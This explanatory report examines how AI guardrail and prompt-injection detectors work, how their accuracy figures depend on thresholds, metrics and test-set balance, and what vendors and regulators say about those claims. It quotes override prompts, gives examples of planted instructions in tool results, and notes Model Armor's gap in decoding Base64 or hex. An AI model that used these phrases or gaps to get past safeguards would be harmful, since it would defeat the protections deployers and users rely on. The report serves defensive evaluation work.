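# Accuracy claims of commercial guardrail and prompt-injection detection products

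## What guardrail products do and how their errors are counted

A guardrail is a filter that screens the text going into or coming out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI agents. It is separate from the model, so a company can add, change or remove it without retraining the model. Cloud platforms and security companies sell guardrails as hosted services, and other organisations publish detectors that anyone can download. Sellers often advertise a single figure, such as 98% or 99% detection, which comes from counting the filter's right and wrong verdicts on a collection of texts. The figure's meaning depends on what the filter was looking for and which errors were counted.

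### The path of one request

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses a task from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work. A user asks a banking agent, a language model that can operate tools, to change a password and pay a bill. A guardrail can screen that message before the model reads it. The model then calls the bank's password tool, which returns a short record containing the words "Password updated." The guardrail can screen this record too, which is useful because emails, web pages and database entries reach the model by the same route, and strangers write some of them. Finally, the guardrail can check the model's reply to the user.

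Microsoft offers checks at four points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the tool call that an agent proposes, the tool's response and the final output. Other products check fewer of these points or added them later. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes its Bedrock Guardrails as protection at the model's boundary, which leaves out tool traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a release that extended the same filters to the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools.

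Developers can also leave user text unchecked by accident. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that, with two of the commands for running a model, the developer must put tags around the user's text. Without the tags, the filter for prompt attacks does not run, so its detection rate is zero. The tags exist because a developer's own instructions ("you are a banking assistant") look much like an attacker's ("you are a chemistry expert").

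When text reaches the guardrail, a detector gives it a score. Many detectors use a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certainly an attack. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a scale from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely attack. Google's guardrail service sorts its findings into low, medium and high confidence, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. The threshold is the score beyond which the guardrail flags the text. The usual default on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.5. Cloudflare's customers set their own threshold by writing a rule such as "block anything that scores below 20".

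What follows a flag is a setting too:

- **Block.** The text goes no further and the user sees a refusal. In Google's service the guardrail only returns a verdict, and the calling application has to carry out the block.
- **Redact.** The guardrail removes the suspect part, or all of it, and lets the request continue. In the experiments of *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to injected instructions, Prompt Guard 2 (a small open detector from Meta) scored every new tool response, and a one-line notice about omitted data replaced each flagged response in full.
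- **Flag only.** The system logs the finding and the text passes. Cloudflare advises customers to start this way, read through the logged prompts, and switch to blocking once the threshold looks right.

Some deployments stop and ask a person instead. Text that the detector does not flag passes unchanged.

In the banking task, PIGuard, an open detector, gave the harmless record "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the top of its scale. A deployment that drops flagged text would lose the confirmation, and the task would fail without any attack. The opposite error, a missed attack, occurs in a calendar task from the same benchmark, where an attacker has written an event's description. When Liu set PIGuard's threshold to flag only 1% of benign tool results, it missed almost every planted instruction.

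### Three jobs under one name

Products sold as guardrails do at least three different jobs, and many do several at once.

Content classification sorts text by subject. Google's categories include hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Jailbreak detection looks for user prompts meant to make a model produce content it is trained or configured to refuse. In a typical example from Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the user tells the model that it is now a chatbot named Yendys, with no limitations. Prompt injection detection looks for text meant to make an application follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result.

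The same text can be an attack for one of these jobs and ordinary for another. AWS gives the example of a banking app user who tells the app to forget its earlier instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. This is a direct prompt injection, but a pizza recipe is harmless, so a content classifier is correct to pass the message. A high score for content classification therefore doesn't show whether a product detects injections like this one.

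A plain request for ways to get firearms illegally is harmful, but it uses no trick. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger version of that detector, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it is harmful or would work. The firearms request is benign under that definition, so even an excellent jailbreak detector may not flag it.

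The difference between direct and indirect injection is less obvious, because the wording can be identical. One of Microsoft's examples is a sentence telling the reader to announce a security breach on the company blog. This is a legitimate instruction if it comes from the head of communications, but an attack if it appears in a document that the agent was only supposed to summarise. A detector that does well on typed prompts has mostly learned to recognise attacks on a chatbot, such as requests to override the rules or drop the persona, and a planted instruction may not resemble these.

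Measurements support this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested two of Meta's open models, Prompt Guard 2 and the content classifier Llama Guard, on a benchmark built from 18 datasets.

| Share of inputs flagged | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Attempts to extract hidden system information | 15.2% | 100.0% |
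| Benign inputs (wrongly flagged) | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Fomin works for Zenity, an AI security company, and the paper promotes a rival kind of detector, so its results should be read with some caution. The two columns are also not quite comparable, since Llama Guard flags more benign text. But the model and its settings stay the same within a column, and the gaps there are very large. Someone who saw only the 97.4% would expect a very different product from someone who saw only the 27.4%. Prompt Guard 2 catches every extraction attempt but little more than a third of the indirect injections. A user would normally type an extraction attempt in directly.

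*SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), reports the same kind of gap in guardrails built on language models. One of them, GuardReasoner, let through 0.9% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Five such guardrails each let through more than half of 203 prompt injections, and the worst let through 91%.

Product labels often blur the difference between jailbreaks and injections. AWS puts jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) under a single "prompt attack" filter. Google has one setting for injection and jailbreaks together. Microsoft separates user prompts from documents, but its shield for user prompts, formerly called "Jailbreak risk detection", now targets what the company calls user prompt injection. Meta dropped the separate "injection" label from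 the second version of Prompt Guard because it had found the category too broad to be useful. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a vendor's paper, argues that existing detectors either treat jailbreaks and injections as one class or cover only one of them, and that toxic text often ends up labelled as a jailbreak. The paper comes from a competitor, but the other vendors' own documentation supports its point about how detectors handle jailbreaks and injections.

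### Detector designs and the companies that sell them

The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which are lists of forbidden phrases or regular expressions that describe the shape of a string, such as a phone number. They take very little computing power, and anyone can see why a rule fired. Wang and colleagues note that these rules miss new wordings. They remain useful for things with a fixed form, such as personal data.

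Small fine-tuned classifiers are the most common design among dedicated injection detectors. A developer takes a small language model and trains it further on many texts labelled as attack or benign until it can separate the two. In the usage example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a message that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The 86M version takes about 92 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics chip, and the smaller 22M version takes about 19. These models can process only short texts at once. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer documents must be split into segments, and testers who do this typically use the highest segment score.

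The third design uses a general language model as a judge. The developer gives the model a question and the text to check, then reads its answer. Liu gave a judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No". *BrowseSafe++* (2026) similarly used a ready-made detection prompt to test sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 18,350 web pages. Judges can use context that a small classifier isn't given, but they are slower, need more memory, and depend heavily on how the question is phrased. When Fomin tried four phrasings on one Llama model, the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the share of benign inputs it wrongly flagged rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

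In the test by Wang and colleagues, the guardrails missed many injections, but none followed an injected instruction instead of performing its safety check.

Three kinds of organisation supply these detectors. Cloud platforms (in this report, Microsoft, Google and AWS) sell guardrails as an extra alongside the models they host. Security companies such as Cloudflare put theirs in the network, in front of a customer's application. Publishers of open models, of which Meta is the best known, release detectors for anyone to run. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* lists eleven entries under prompt injection (two hosted services and nine classifiers) and another seventeen under content safety.

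The groups overlap, since a commercial product may run on an open model. Meta's licence requires products that contain its Llama models to display the words "Built with Llama", and those words appear in Cloudflare's announcement of its filter for unsafe prompts. Open detectors also matter because outsiders can test them without the seller's help. Liu compared fifteen, some after accepting a licence, and left out the commercial services because they are closed.

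### Counting the errors

Testers have to decide which texts in a test are attacks before they can count errors. The pizza message counts as an attack in a test of injection detection but as benign in a test of content classification. Liu labeled tool results mechanically, running the same tool calls in a clean environment and in one with planted attacks, then counting any result that differed as injected.

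Each input then has one of four outcomes.

| | The guardrail flags it | The guardrail passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): a missed attack |
| **Benign input** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and 900 benign inputs through a guardrail, which flags 90 of the attacks and 45 of the benign inputs. That gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 45 false positives (FP) and 855 true negatives (TN). All the common metrics are calculated from these four numbers.

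| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or true-positive rate) | Share of attacks that the guardrail flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that really are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 135 = 66.7% |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs with the right verdict | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 945 / 1,000 = 94.5% |
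| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 235 = 76.6% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two values, so F1 is nearer to the 66.7% precision than to the 90% detection rate. F1 ignores the 855 true negatives. The detection rate depends only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on benign inputs. Precision, accuracy and F1 depend on both groups, so they also change with the mix of inputs the tester chose. On the same thousand inputs, the same guardrail has a detection rate of 90%, an accuracy of 94.5% and an F1 of 76.6%.

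Researchers sometimes count misses instead of detections. The "pass guardrail rate" in Wang and colleagues is the share of attacks that get past the filter, or 100% minus the detection rate. Their "attack success rate" counts an attack only if it gets past the guardrail and the model then produces the harmful answer. The two rates can differ widely, and a low attack success rate can be due entirely to the model. The first version of Prompt Guard stopped none of 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali, a pass guardrail rate of 100%, but the attack success rate was 4.4%. It was also 4.4% with no guardrail, because the model behind the filter, Llama 3 8B, did not produce harmful answers to the other prompts.

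The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool result or per task. An agent may read several tool results during one task, and a single false alarm can stop it. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of 339 harmless tool results, and 59.8% of the 97 tasks had at least one of those false alarms.

Each of these numbers applies to a single threshold. Changing the threshold moves some inputs to a different column in the table of outcomes. The detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold are together called the operating point, which in the worked example is 90% detection at 5% false positives. Fomin reports two operating points for the paper's proposed detector. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 66.7% of indirect injections and 6.8% of benign inputs, and at 0.9 it flagged 53.1% and 3.7%.

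The base rate is the share of real traffic that consists of attacks. It depends on the application and its users, and no guardrail setting changes it. But a tester can choose any share for a test set. Attacks make up 10% of the thousand inputs above and 47% of Fomin's benchmark. When an agent screens every tool result, Liu expects far more benign results than injected ones.

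## What vendors claim and what they disclose

On 16 September 2025, two large security companies each announced that they were buying a guardrail start-up and gave an accuracy figure for its product. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that Pangea's technology blocks prompt injections and jailbreaks "with up to 99% efficacy". Check Point (2025) put Lakera's detection rate above 98% and its false positive rate below 0.5%. Similar figures appear on product pages and in release notes. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime*, a 2026 page for its product Falcon Guardian, advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertises filters that block up to 88% of harmful text and images.

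The table lists each figure with what the company disclosed about it. It also covers Microsoft's and Google's hosted filters and, for comparison, Meta's open detector.

| Product | Figure | Metric named | Test data | Threshold | False-positive rate | Tester | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea (CrowdStrike) | up to 99% | "efficacy" | internal benchmark, no description | not stated | not stated | internal | September 2025 |
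| Falcon Guardian (CrowdStrike) | 99% | "detection efficacy" | internal benchmark, no description | not stated | not stated | internal | 2026 |
| Lakera (Check Point) | above 98% | detection rate | not stated | not stated | below 0.5% | not stated | September 2025 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | up to 88% | share of harmful content blocked | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | March 2025 |
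| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | none | none | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | undated documentation |
| Model Armor (Google) | none | none | not stated | three settings, described in words | "very low" to "high" | not stated | undated documentation |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (Meta) | 97.5% | recall (detection rate) | private benchmark of English jailbreaks | the one that gives 1% false positives; score not stated | 1% | Meta | 2025 |

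The table lists no outside testers and gives no threshold for any of the commercial figures. A customer who uses one of these products at its default setting therefore cannot tell whether that setting produced the advertised figure.

### Pangea's 99%

The 99% figure predates the CrowdStrike deal. In February 2025 Pangea announced a filter called Prompt Guard (no relation to Meta's detector of the same name) that could detect indirect injections and other techniques with "over 99% efficacy". Seven months later CrowdStrike claimed "up to 99%". No single number can satisfy both claims, because the wording changed from a minimum to a maximum. CrowdStrike gave no reason for the change, which may only reflect more cautious legal review.

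Strictly, "up to 99%" means only that at least one measurement, under some conditions, came out at 99%. Suppose a company tests its detector on five collections of attacks and catches 99%, 91%, 84%, 70% and 45%. It could claim "up to 99%", and so could a company whose detector catches 99% every time. Reporting the average or the worst result would distinguish the two detectors.

"Efficacy" is just as vague. It isn't a standard metric, and it could mean the detection rate, accuracy, F1 or something else. On another page, Pangea did name its metrics, reporting 99% accuracy and an F1 score of 95.2 for Prompt Guard. If both figures come from the same test, readers can infer a good deal about that test from them.

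Pangea's 99% accuracy is compatible with a product that misses one attack in eleven. In a test of 1,000 texts, 99% accuracy means ten wrong verdicts, so FP + FN = 10. An F1 of 0.952 then gives 2TP / (2TP + 10) = 0.952, or about 99 attacks caught. If all ten errors were missed attacks, the filter caught 99 of 109, a detection rate of 91%. If all ten were false alarms, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign texts. In either case, attacks made up only about a tenth of the test, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored around 90% for accuracy. Rounding in the 99% could change the share of attacks, but the lower limit of 91% for the detection rate depends only on F1. Pangea did not say whether its "99% efficacy" referred to this accuracy figure.

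A footnote in CrowdStrike's September release attributes the performance figures to "internal benchmark testing on GPU-based edge deployment". "Internal" presumably means that CrowdStrike ran the test itself. The detector ran on graphics chips close to where requests arrive, which would help it answer in under 30 milliseconds, the speed that the release advertises. A customer who sends every prompt to a distant data centre, or runs the detector on ordinary processors, should expect a longer wait. Hardware normally has little influence on whether a verdict is right, so these details don't help to explain the 99% figure.

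The wording kept changing after that:

| CrowdStrike page | Detection claim | Latency | Footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase announcement, September 2025 | "up to 99% efficacy" | under 30 ms | internal benchmark, GPU-based edge deployment |
| Web page after the purchase | "up to 99% efficacy" | under 30 ms | internal benchmark |
| Product launch, December 2025 | no percentage; over 180 known techniques | none | none |
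| Falcon Guardian page, 2026 | 99%; over 200 techniques | 100 ms or less | internal benchmark |
| Later Falcon Guardian page | none | none | none |

The second row comes from CrowdStrike's *Secure AI where AI happens*, the third from the launch release, CrowdStrike (2025), and the last from CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*. The 2026 page drops "up to", which makes the claim stronger than it was a year earlier, but the latency limit has more than tripled. A larger model, different hardware, longer inputs or a more cautious promise could explain the higher limit. CrowdStrike does not explain the change, and the footnote is now too short to help. The count of techniques cannot replace a detection rate, because a vendor can know a technique and still miss most attacks that use it.

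### Lakera's 98%

Check Point's claim is the better of the two September claims because it gives a false-positive rate as well as a detection rate. If both figures hold at the same threshold on the same data, they describe an operating point at which the filter misses fewer than 2 attacks in 100 and wrongly flags fewer than 5 benign texts in 1,000. Check Point did not say that they do, and its announcement has no footnote on testing.

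Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* gives different numbers from Check Point's. It lists 97.7% on PINT, a benchmark that Lakera built, with 0.16% false positives and a latency under 17 milliseconds. The page is probably older than the Check Point deal, because it mentions 35 million attack data points from Gandalf, Lakera's public game in which players try to outwit an AI, whereas Check Point counts more than 80 million. The two sets of numbers don't contradict each other, since a PINT score is not a detection rate and 0.16% is below Check Point's 0.5%.

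That autumn, Lakera (2025) announced a third false-positive rate, "as low as 0.1-0.2%", for a new feature that adjusts the filter to each customer's normal traffic. Like "up to", "as low as" gives only the best result. A filter that learns to flag less may also miss more attacks, and the announcement gives no detection rate after the adjustment. A passage on transparency in testing mentions representative workloads and a fixed test setup, but Lakera published no data with it.

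The same announcement reports an accuracy gain of over 200% for content moderation in languages such as Hindi and Chinese, on a benchmark that Lakera deliberately made difficult. Accuracy therefore more than tripled, and since it cannot exceed 100%, the old filter must have been right less than a third of the time on that material.

Lakera's technical documentation is more careful than its marketing. *Baselining Performance Metrics* advises customers to collect labelled attacks and benign prompts, run them through the filter and count the true and false positives and negatives. Its worked example has 50 attacks and 950 benign prompts, a mix Lakera says it chose because real traffic contains far more benign prompts than attacks. The filter catches 48 attacks and raises 3 false alarms, which gives a recall of 96.0%, an accuracy of 99.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.32%. A vendor could advertise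 the 99.5% figure even though the filter missed 2 of the 50 attacks.

Reporters handled Check Point's numbers in different ways. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera in push for enterprise AI* described Lakera's platform as "claiming" the rates. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* said the product "has been shown to deliver" them, but mentions no test. Coverage of Pangea's 99% figure in February had been similarly mixed. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed it to the company and SecurityWeek put it in quotation marks, while SecurityBrief UK stated it as fact, in wording close to Pangea's announcement. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* (2026) attributed the newer 99% figure to CrowdStrike. A buyer can find these figures in several places, but each time they come from the vendor.

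### The AWS figures

AWS has used the number 88 for two different metrics. In its March 2025 release, AWS said customers can "block up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images), which is a detection rate. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, an AWS blog post about the same filters, gives the figure as "up to 88% accuracy", which also counts the benign items that a filter correctly lets through.

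Both statements can describe the same test result only if the filter wrongly blocks 12% of benign items, about one in eight, or if the test had no benign items. A filter that catches 88% of the harmful items and gives the right verdict on 88% of all items must also be right on 88% of any benign ones. It seems more likely that somebody at AWS used "accuracy" loosely. Neither statement gives the rate at which the filter blocks harmless pictures.

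The post also explains that customers can set a threshold from low to high for each category of content, but it doesn't state which setting reached 88%. It demonstrates the filter on two requests for help bypassing a company's network security, one with a diagram and one in text only. The filter was set to High and blocked both.

The 88% covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct as well as prompt attacks, and AWS publishes no breakdown. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, displays "up to 99% accuracy" beside the 88%. The 99% figure is for Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that tests whether a model's answers agree with rules taken from a document such as a staff handbook. It concerns factual errors, but someone skimming the page could easily mistake it for the share of attacks caught.

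In July 2024, BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* reported an older Amazon claim that the guardrails block as much as 85% more harmful content than the models' built-in protection does alone. If a model alone stops 40 of 100 harmful requests, 85% more makes 74, but if it stops 20, the total is only 37. The claim can't be converted into a detection rate without the model's own rate. Going from 85% to 88% is also not a three-point improvement, because the 85% is an increase and the 88% is a share.

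AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) again presents accuracy results as increases. It introduced a "Standard" tier of filters alongside the existing "Classic" tier, and reports that the new tier raised recall by 32% and balanced accuracy by 18% for denied topics, which are subjects that a customer chooses to ban. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that pass, so the proportion of benign inputs in the test set does not affect it.

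AWS reports that its new tier raises recall by 32% and the average of recall and the share of benign inputs passed by 18%, but doesn't say whether these are percentage points or percentages of the old tier's results. If they are percentage points, the two rates together rose by 36 points. Recall accounts for 32 of those, so the share of benign inputs passed rose by 4 points and the false-positive rate fell by 4. If they are percentages of the old results, the change in the false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures alone. AWS calls its false-positive rates "consistently low" without giving a number. It also reports a lead of 33–49% in recall over competitors in several languages, but doesn't name the competitors.

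For harmful content, AWS reports a gain in recall of more than 15% "according to our tests". Existing guardrails stay on the Classic tier, which does not have this gain, until the customer changes them.

### No rates from Microsoft or Google

Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, its filter for prompt attacks, gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. Microsoft lists the kinds of attack the filter recognises, with examples, and explains that an application receives two true-or-false values, one for whether the filter detected an attack and one for whether it blocked the text. It advises customers troubled by false alarms to log detections instead of blocking text, check which kinds of attack trigger the alarms, and consider exempting trusted sources from document scanning.

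In an earlier version of the documentation, Microsoft listed eight languages in which it had trained and tested the filter, and told customers to do their own testing in all cases. The company evidently has test results but published only the languages. Its marketing piece *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* goes further, promising "an unparalleled level of protection" and fewer false positives. It gives no figures for either claim and no baseline for the false-positive comparison.

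Google Cloud comes closer to disclosing an operating point, but it gives no numbers. The documentation for its filter, Model Armor, describes the risk of false positives as very low when the filter flags only high-confidence findings, moderate at medium confidence and above, and high at low confidence and above. "Very low" could mean one benign prompt in a thousand or one in fifty. For prompt injection, Google suggests starting at the medium threshold, except in applications such as Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, where it recommends the high threshold "to avoid false positives". It then advises customers to test the filter on known good and bad examples and measure false positives on their typical traffic. The sales page, Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, describes a product that blocks sophisticated injection and jailbreaking techniques, but gives no blocking rate, so customers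 have to measure it themselves.

Google publishes some of the limits of its filter, Model Armor. The filter does not decode text in Base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and it checks each message separately from the rest of the conversation. Developers can act on this information, for example by decoding text before the check. A detection rate, even an accurate one, would not have revealed the decoding limit unless the test included encoded attacks.

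Without an advertised accuracy rate for either filter, customers have to do all the measurement themselves. The omission isn't evidence that either filter works badly, and it means there is no advertised rate to exaggerate.

### Meta's operating point

Meta discloses far more about Prompt Guard 2, which it releases for free. According to the model card, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the 86M version caught 97.5% of attacks, the smaller 22M version caught 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%.

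The card also gives each model's AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In English, the two models had similar AUCs, 0.987 for the old one and 0.998 for the new one. But at a 1% false positive rate, the old model missed nearly four in five attacks, while the new one missed one in forty. A seller of the old model could truthfully have advertised "98.7%". Meta also published the old model's 21.2% detection rate, which it had little reason to withhold because the new model did much better.

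Meta kept the benchmark private. According to the card, its datasets are separate from those used in training, to test how the models handle unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar benign text. The benchmark covers direct jailbreaks, and the detection rates are for English only. For other languages, the card gives only the AUC, which is 0.995 for the larger model and 0.942 for the smaller. A separate table has results from simulated agents.

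Even Meta's model card omits the names of the datasets, the number of texts, and the score threshold at which the false-positive rate reached 1%. The card's sample code picks the more likely of the two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, but Meta doesn't indicate on the card whether the 97.5% was measured at that threshold. A developer who copies the code may be running the detector at a different threshold from the one behind the advertised figure.

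The card warns that attackers may design attacks to evade the detector and that results depend on the application. Anyone can download the model and test it. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, reports 97.3% detection on one set of attacks but an F1 of only 0.24 on another dataset.

### What could be public without the test data

There are two serious arguments for keeping test data private. The first is overfitting, since developers can train on a public test set, deliberately or because it ends up in a larger collection, and their scores rise without any improvement on new attacks. The second is security, since attackers could use a list of attacks with the filter's verdicts to find which ones get through, and even without the verdicts the list would be useful for practice.

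Both arguments are sound, but neither removes the problem entirely. A company that tests each new version on the same private set and keeps the best-scoring one gradually fits its product to that set too. Anyone who can get an account, including an attacker, can query a hosted filter. Lakera's guide to measuring performance refers to a monthly request limit in trial agreements, so a prospective customer, or someone posing as one, can already try out attacks on the live product.

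Vendors could fill in most of the blanks in the table without revealing any test prompts. CrowdStrike, for example, could say whether "efficacy" means detection rate or accuracy, and give the false-positive rate and the threshold. Vendors could also disclose the date, the product version, the languages and the share of indirect injections.

The number of attacks tested would also be useful. A filter that catches 99 of 100 attacks has a measured detection rate of 99%, but its true rate on attacks of the same kind could plausibly be as low as 95% because the sample is small. If it catches 9,900 of 10,000, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points either way. A vendor could also publish a few sample prompts, or give the full set of prompts to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement.

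One smaller vendor has published much of this. Constellation Network's *Gate AI Prompt Injection Benchmark* describes how the company chose a single threshold and applied it to every dataset. Using data held back from training, it picked the threshold with the best F1 score among those that kept the false-positive rate at or below 1%. For comparisons with competitors that publish a false-positive rate, it reset its own threshold to match that rate. The paper also lists checks for near-duplicate texts and for whether rewording an attack changes the verdict. The company has an incentive to report good results for its own product, but these disclosures let readers see what its numbers refer to.

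### What advertising law requires

Vendors in the United States have a legal duty to back up their figures. Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In April 2025, the FTC applied it to a product that resembles a guardrail in that it sorts text into two groups and its maker advertised an accuracy percentage.

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In its complaint, the FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC said the accuracy was low because the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users were submitting marketing text.

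The FTC was also a little imprecise about metrics. Chris Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the 53% as the detector's result on AI-generated, non-academic text. By that description, 53% is a detection rate, and the coin comparison holds only if the detector also wrongly flagged about half of the human writing. Even if it didn't, a detector that misses 47% of AI-generated text falls far short of what Workado advertised.

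Workado settled, so the complaint's allegations remain unproven. The FTC charged that the 98% figure was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it when it made the claim. Under the last charge, other vendors would also be at fault for publishing a figure before testing it, even if the test later confirmed the figure.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado by three votes to none. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. According to the FTC's analysis, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement by email and file compliance reports. The order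 runs for 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

The order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, but guardrail vendors are still subject to the Act itself. The FTC faulted Workado for lacking evidence and did not suggest that the company should have published its test data. CrowdStrike's internal benchmark may therefore be good enough evidence, even though its customers cannot see it. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), another law firm's note, describes the standard for AI performance claims as still under development, but expects it to require information about both testing and training. The Workado documents mention no guardrail vendor, and they leave open how the FTC would treat "up to 99% efficacy", a claim that specifies neither a metric nor the kind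 of text it applies to.

The proposed order requires Workado not only to hold evidence for its claims about a detector's performance, but also to post a description of that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. If CrowdStrike or Check Point posted a similar description, it would have to include some information about the test behind the claimed number.

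## How thresholds, metrics and test-set balance change a reported score

A useful description of the test behind an advertised figure must include the threshold, because a detector's detection rate can change with it. In an invented example, a detector scores 10 attacks and 20 benign texts, and flags every text that scores at or above the threshold. The attacks score 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.55, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06. Seven benign texts score 0.93, 0.61, 0.42, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.08, and the other thirteen score below 0.05.

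| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Benign texts flagged | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 4 of 20 | 20% | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0.72 |
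| 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 7 of 20 | 35% | 0.74 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these detection rates, from 30% to 100%, without changing the detector or the test. The AUC is 0.90 at every threshold because it is the share of attack-benign pairs in which the attack scores higher, here 180 of 200. F1 also gives little help in choosing a row, because it stays between 0.71 and 0.74 as the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.05, while the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 35%. A tester who picked the highest unrounded F1 would choose the bottom row.

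Commercial filters have the same trade-off. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) work for Constellation Network, which sells the Gate AI filter. Their paper, *Gate AI*, reports the filter's results at two thresholds. At the stricter threshold, it caught 95.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of benign texts. At the looser one, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. The company could advertise a detection rate of either 95% or 99% for the same filter on the same data.

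Testers need to calculate error rates by counting results at the threshold itself. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 published operating points for guardrails that compare texts by similarity. The software had estimated the rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring thresholds. A simple classifier may produce only a few distinct scores, so this method can report rates that no threshold gives. For one such classifier, the published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count found 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%.

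### Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector that catches 95% of attacks may be worse than one that catches 90% if it also flags more benign text. Testers can compare detectors fairly by setting them all to the same false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, a tester runs 1,000 benign texts through each detector, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets that detector's threshold between the tenth and eleventh. Each detector then wrongly flags ten texts, and the one that catches more attacks is better at that false-positive rate.

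Thresholds chosen to give a fixed false-positive rate can be far from the usual default of 0.5. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) fixed that rate at 1% on 399 benign prompts from a public dataset. The thresholds were 0.028 for an open detector from ProtectAI, a security company, and 0.004 for the 86M version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Testing both at 0.5 would have compared them at different false-positive rates.

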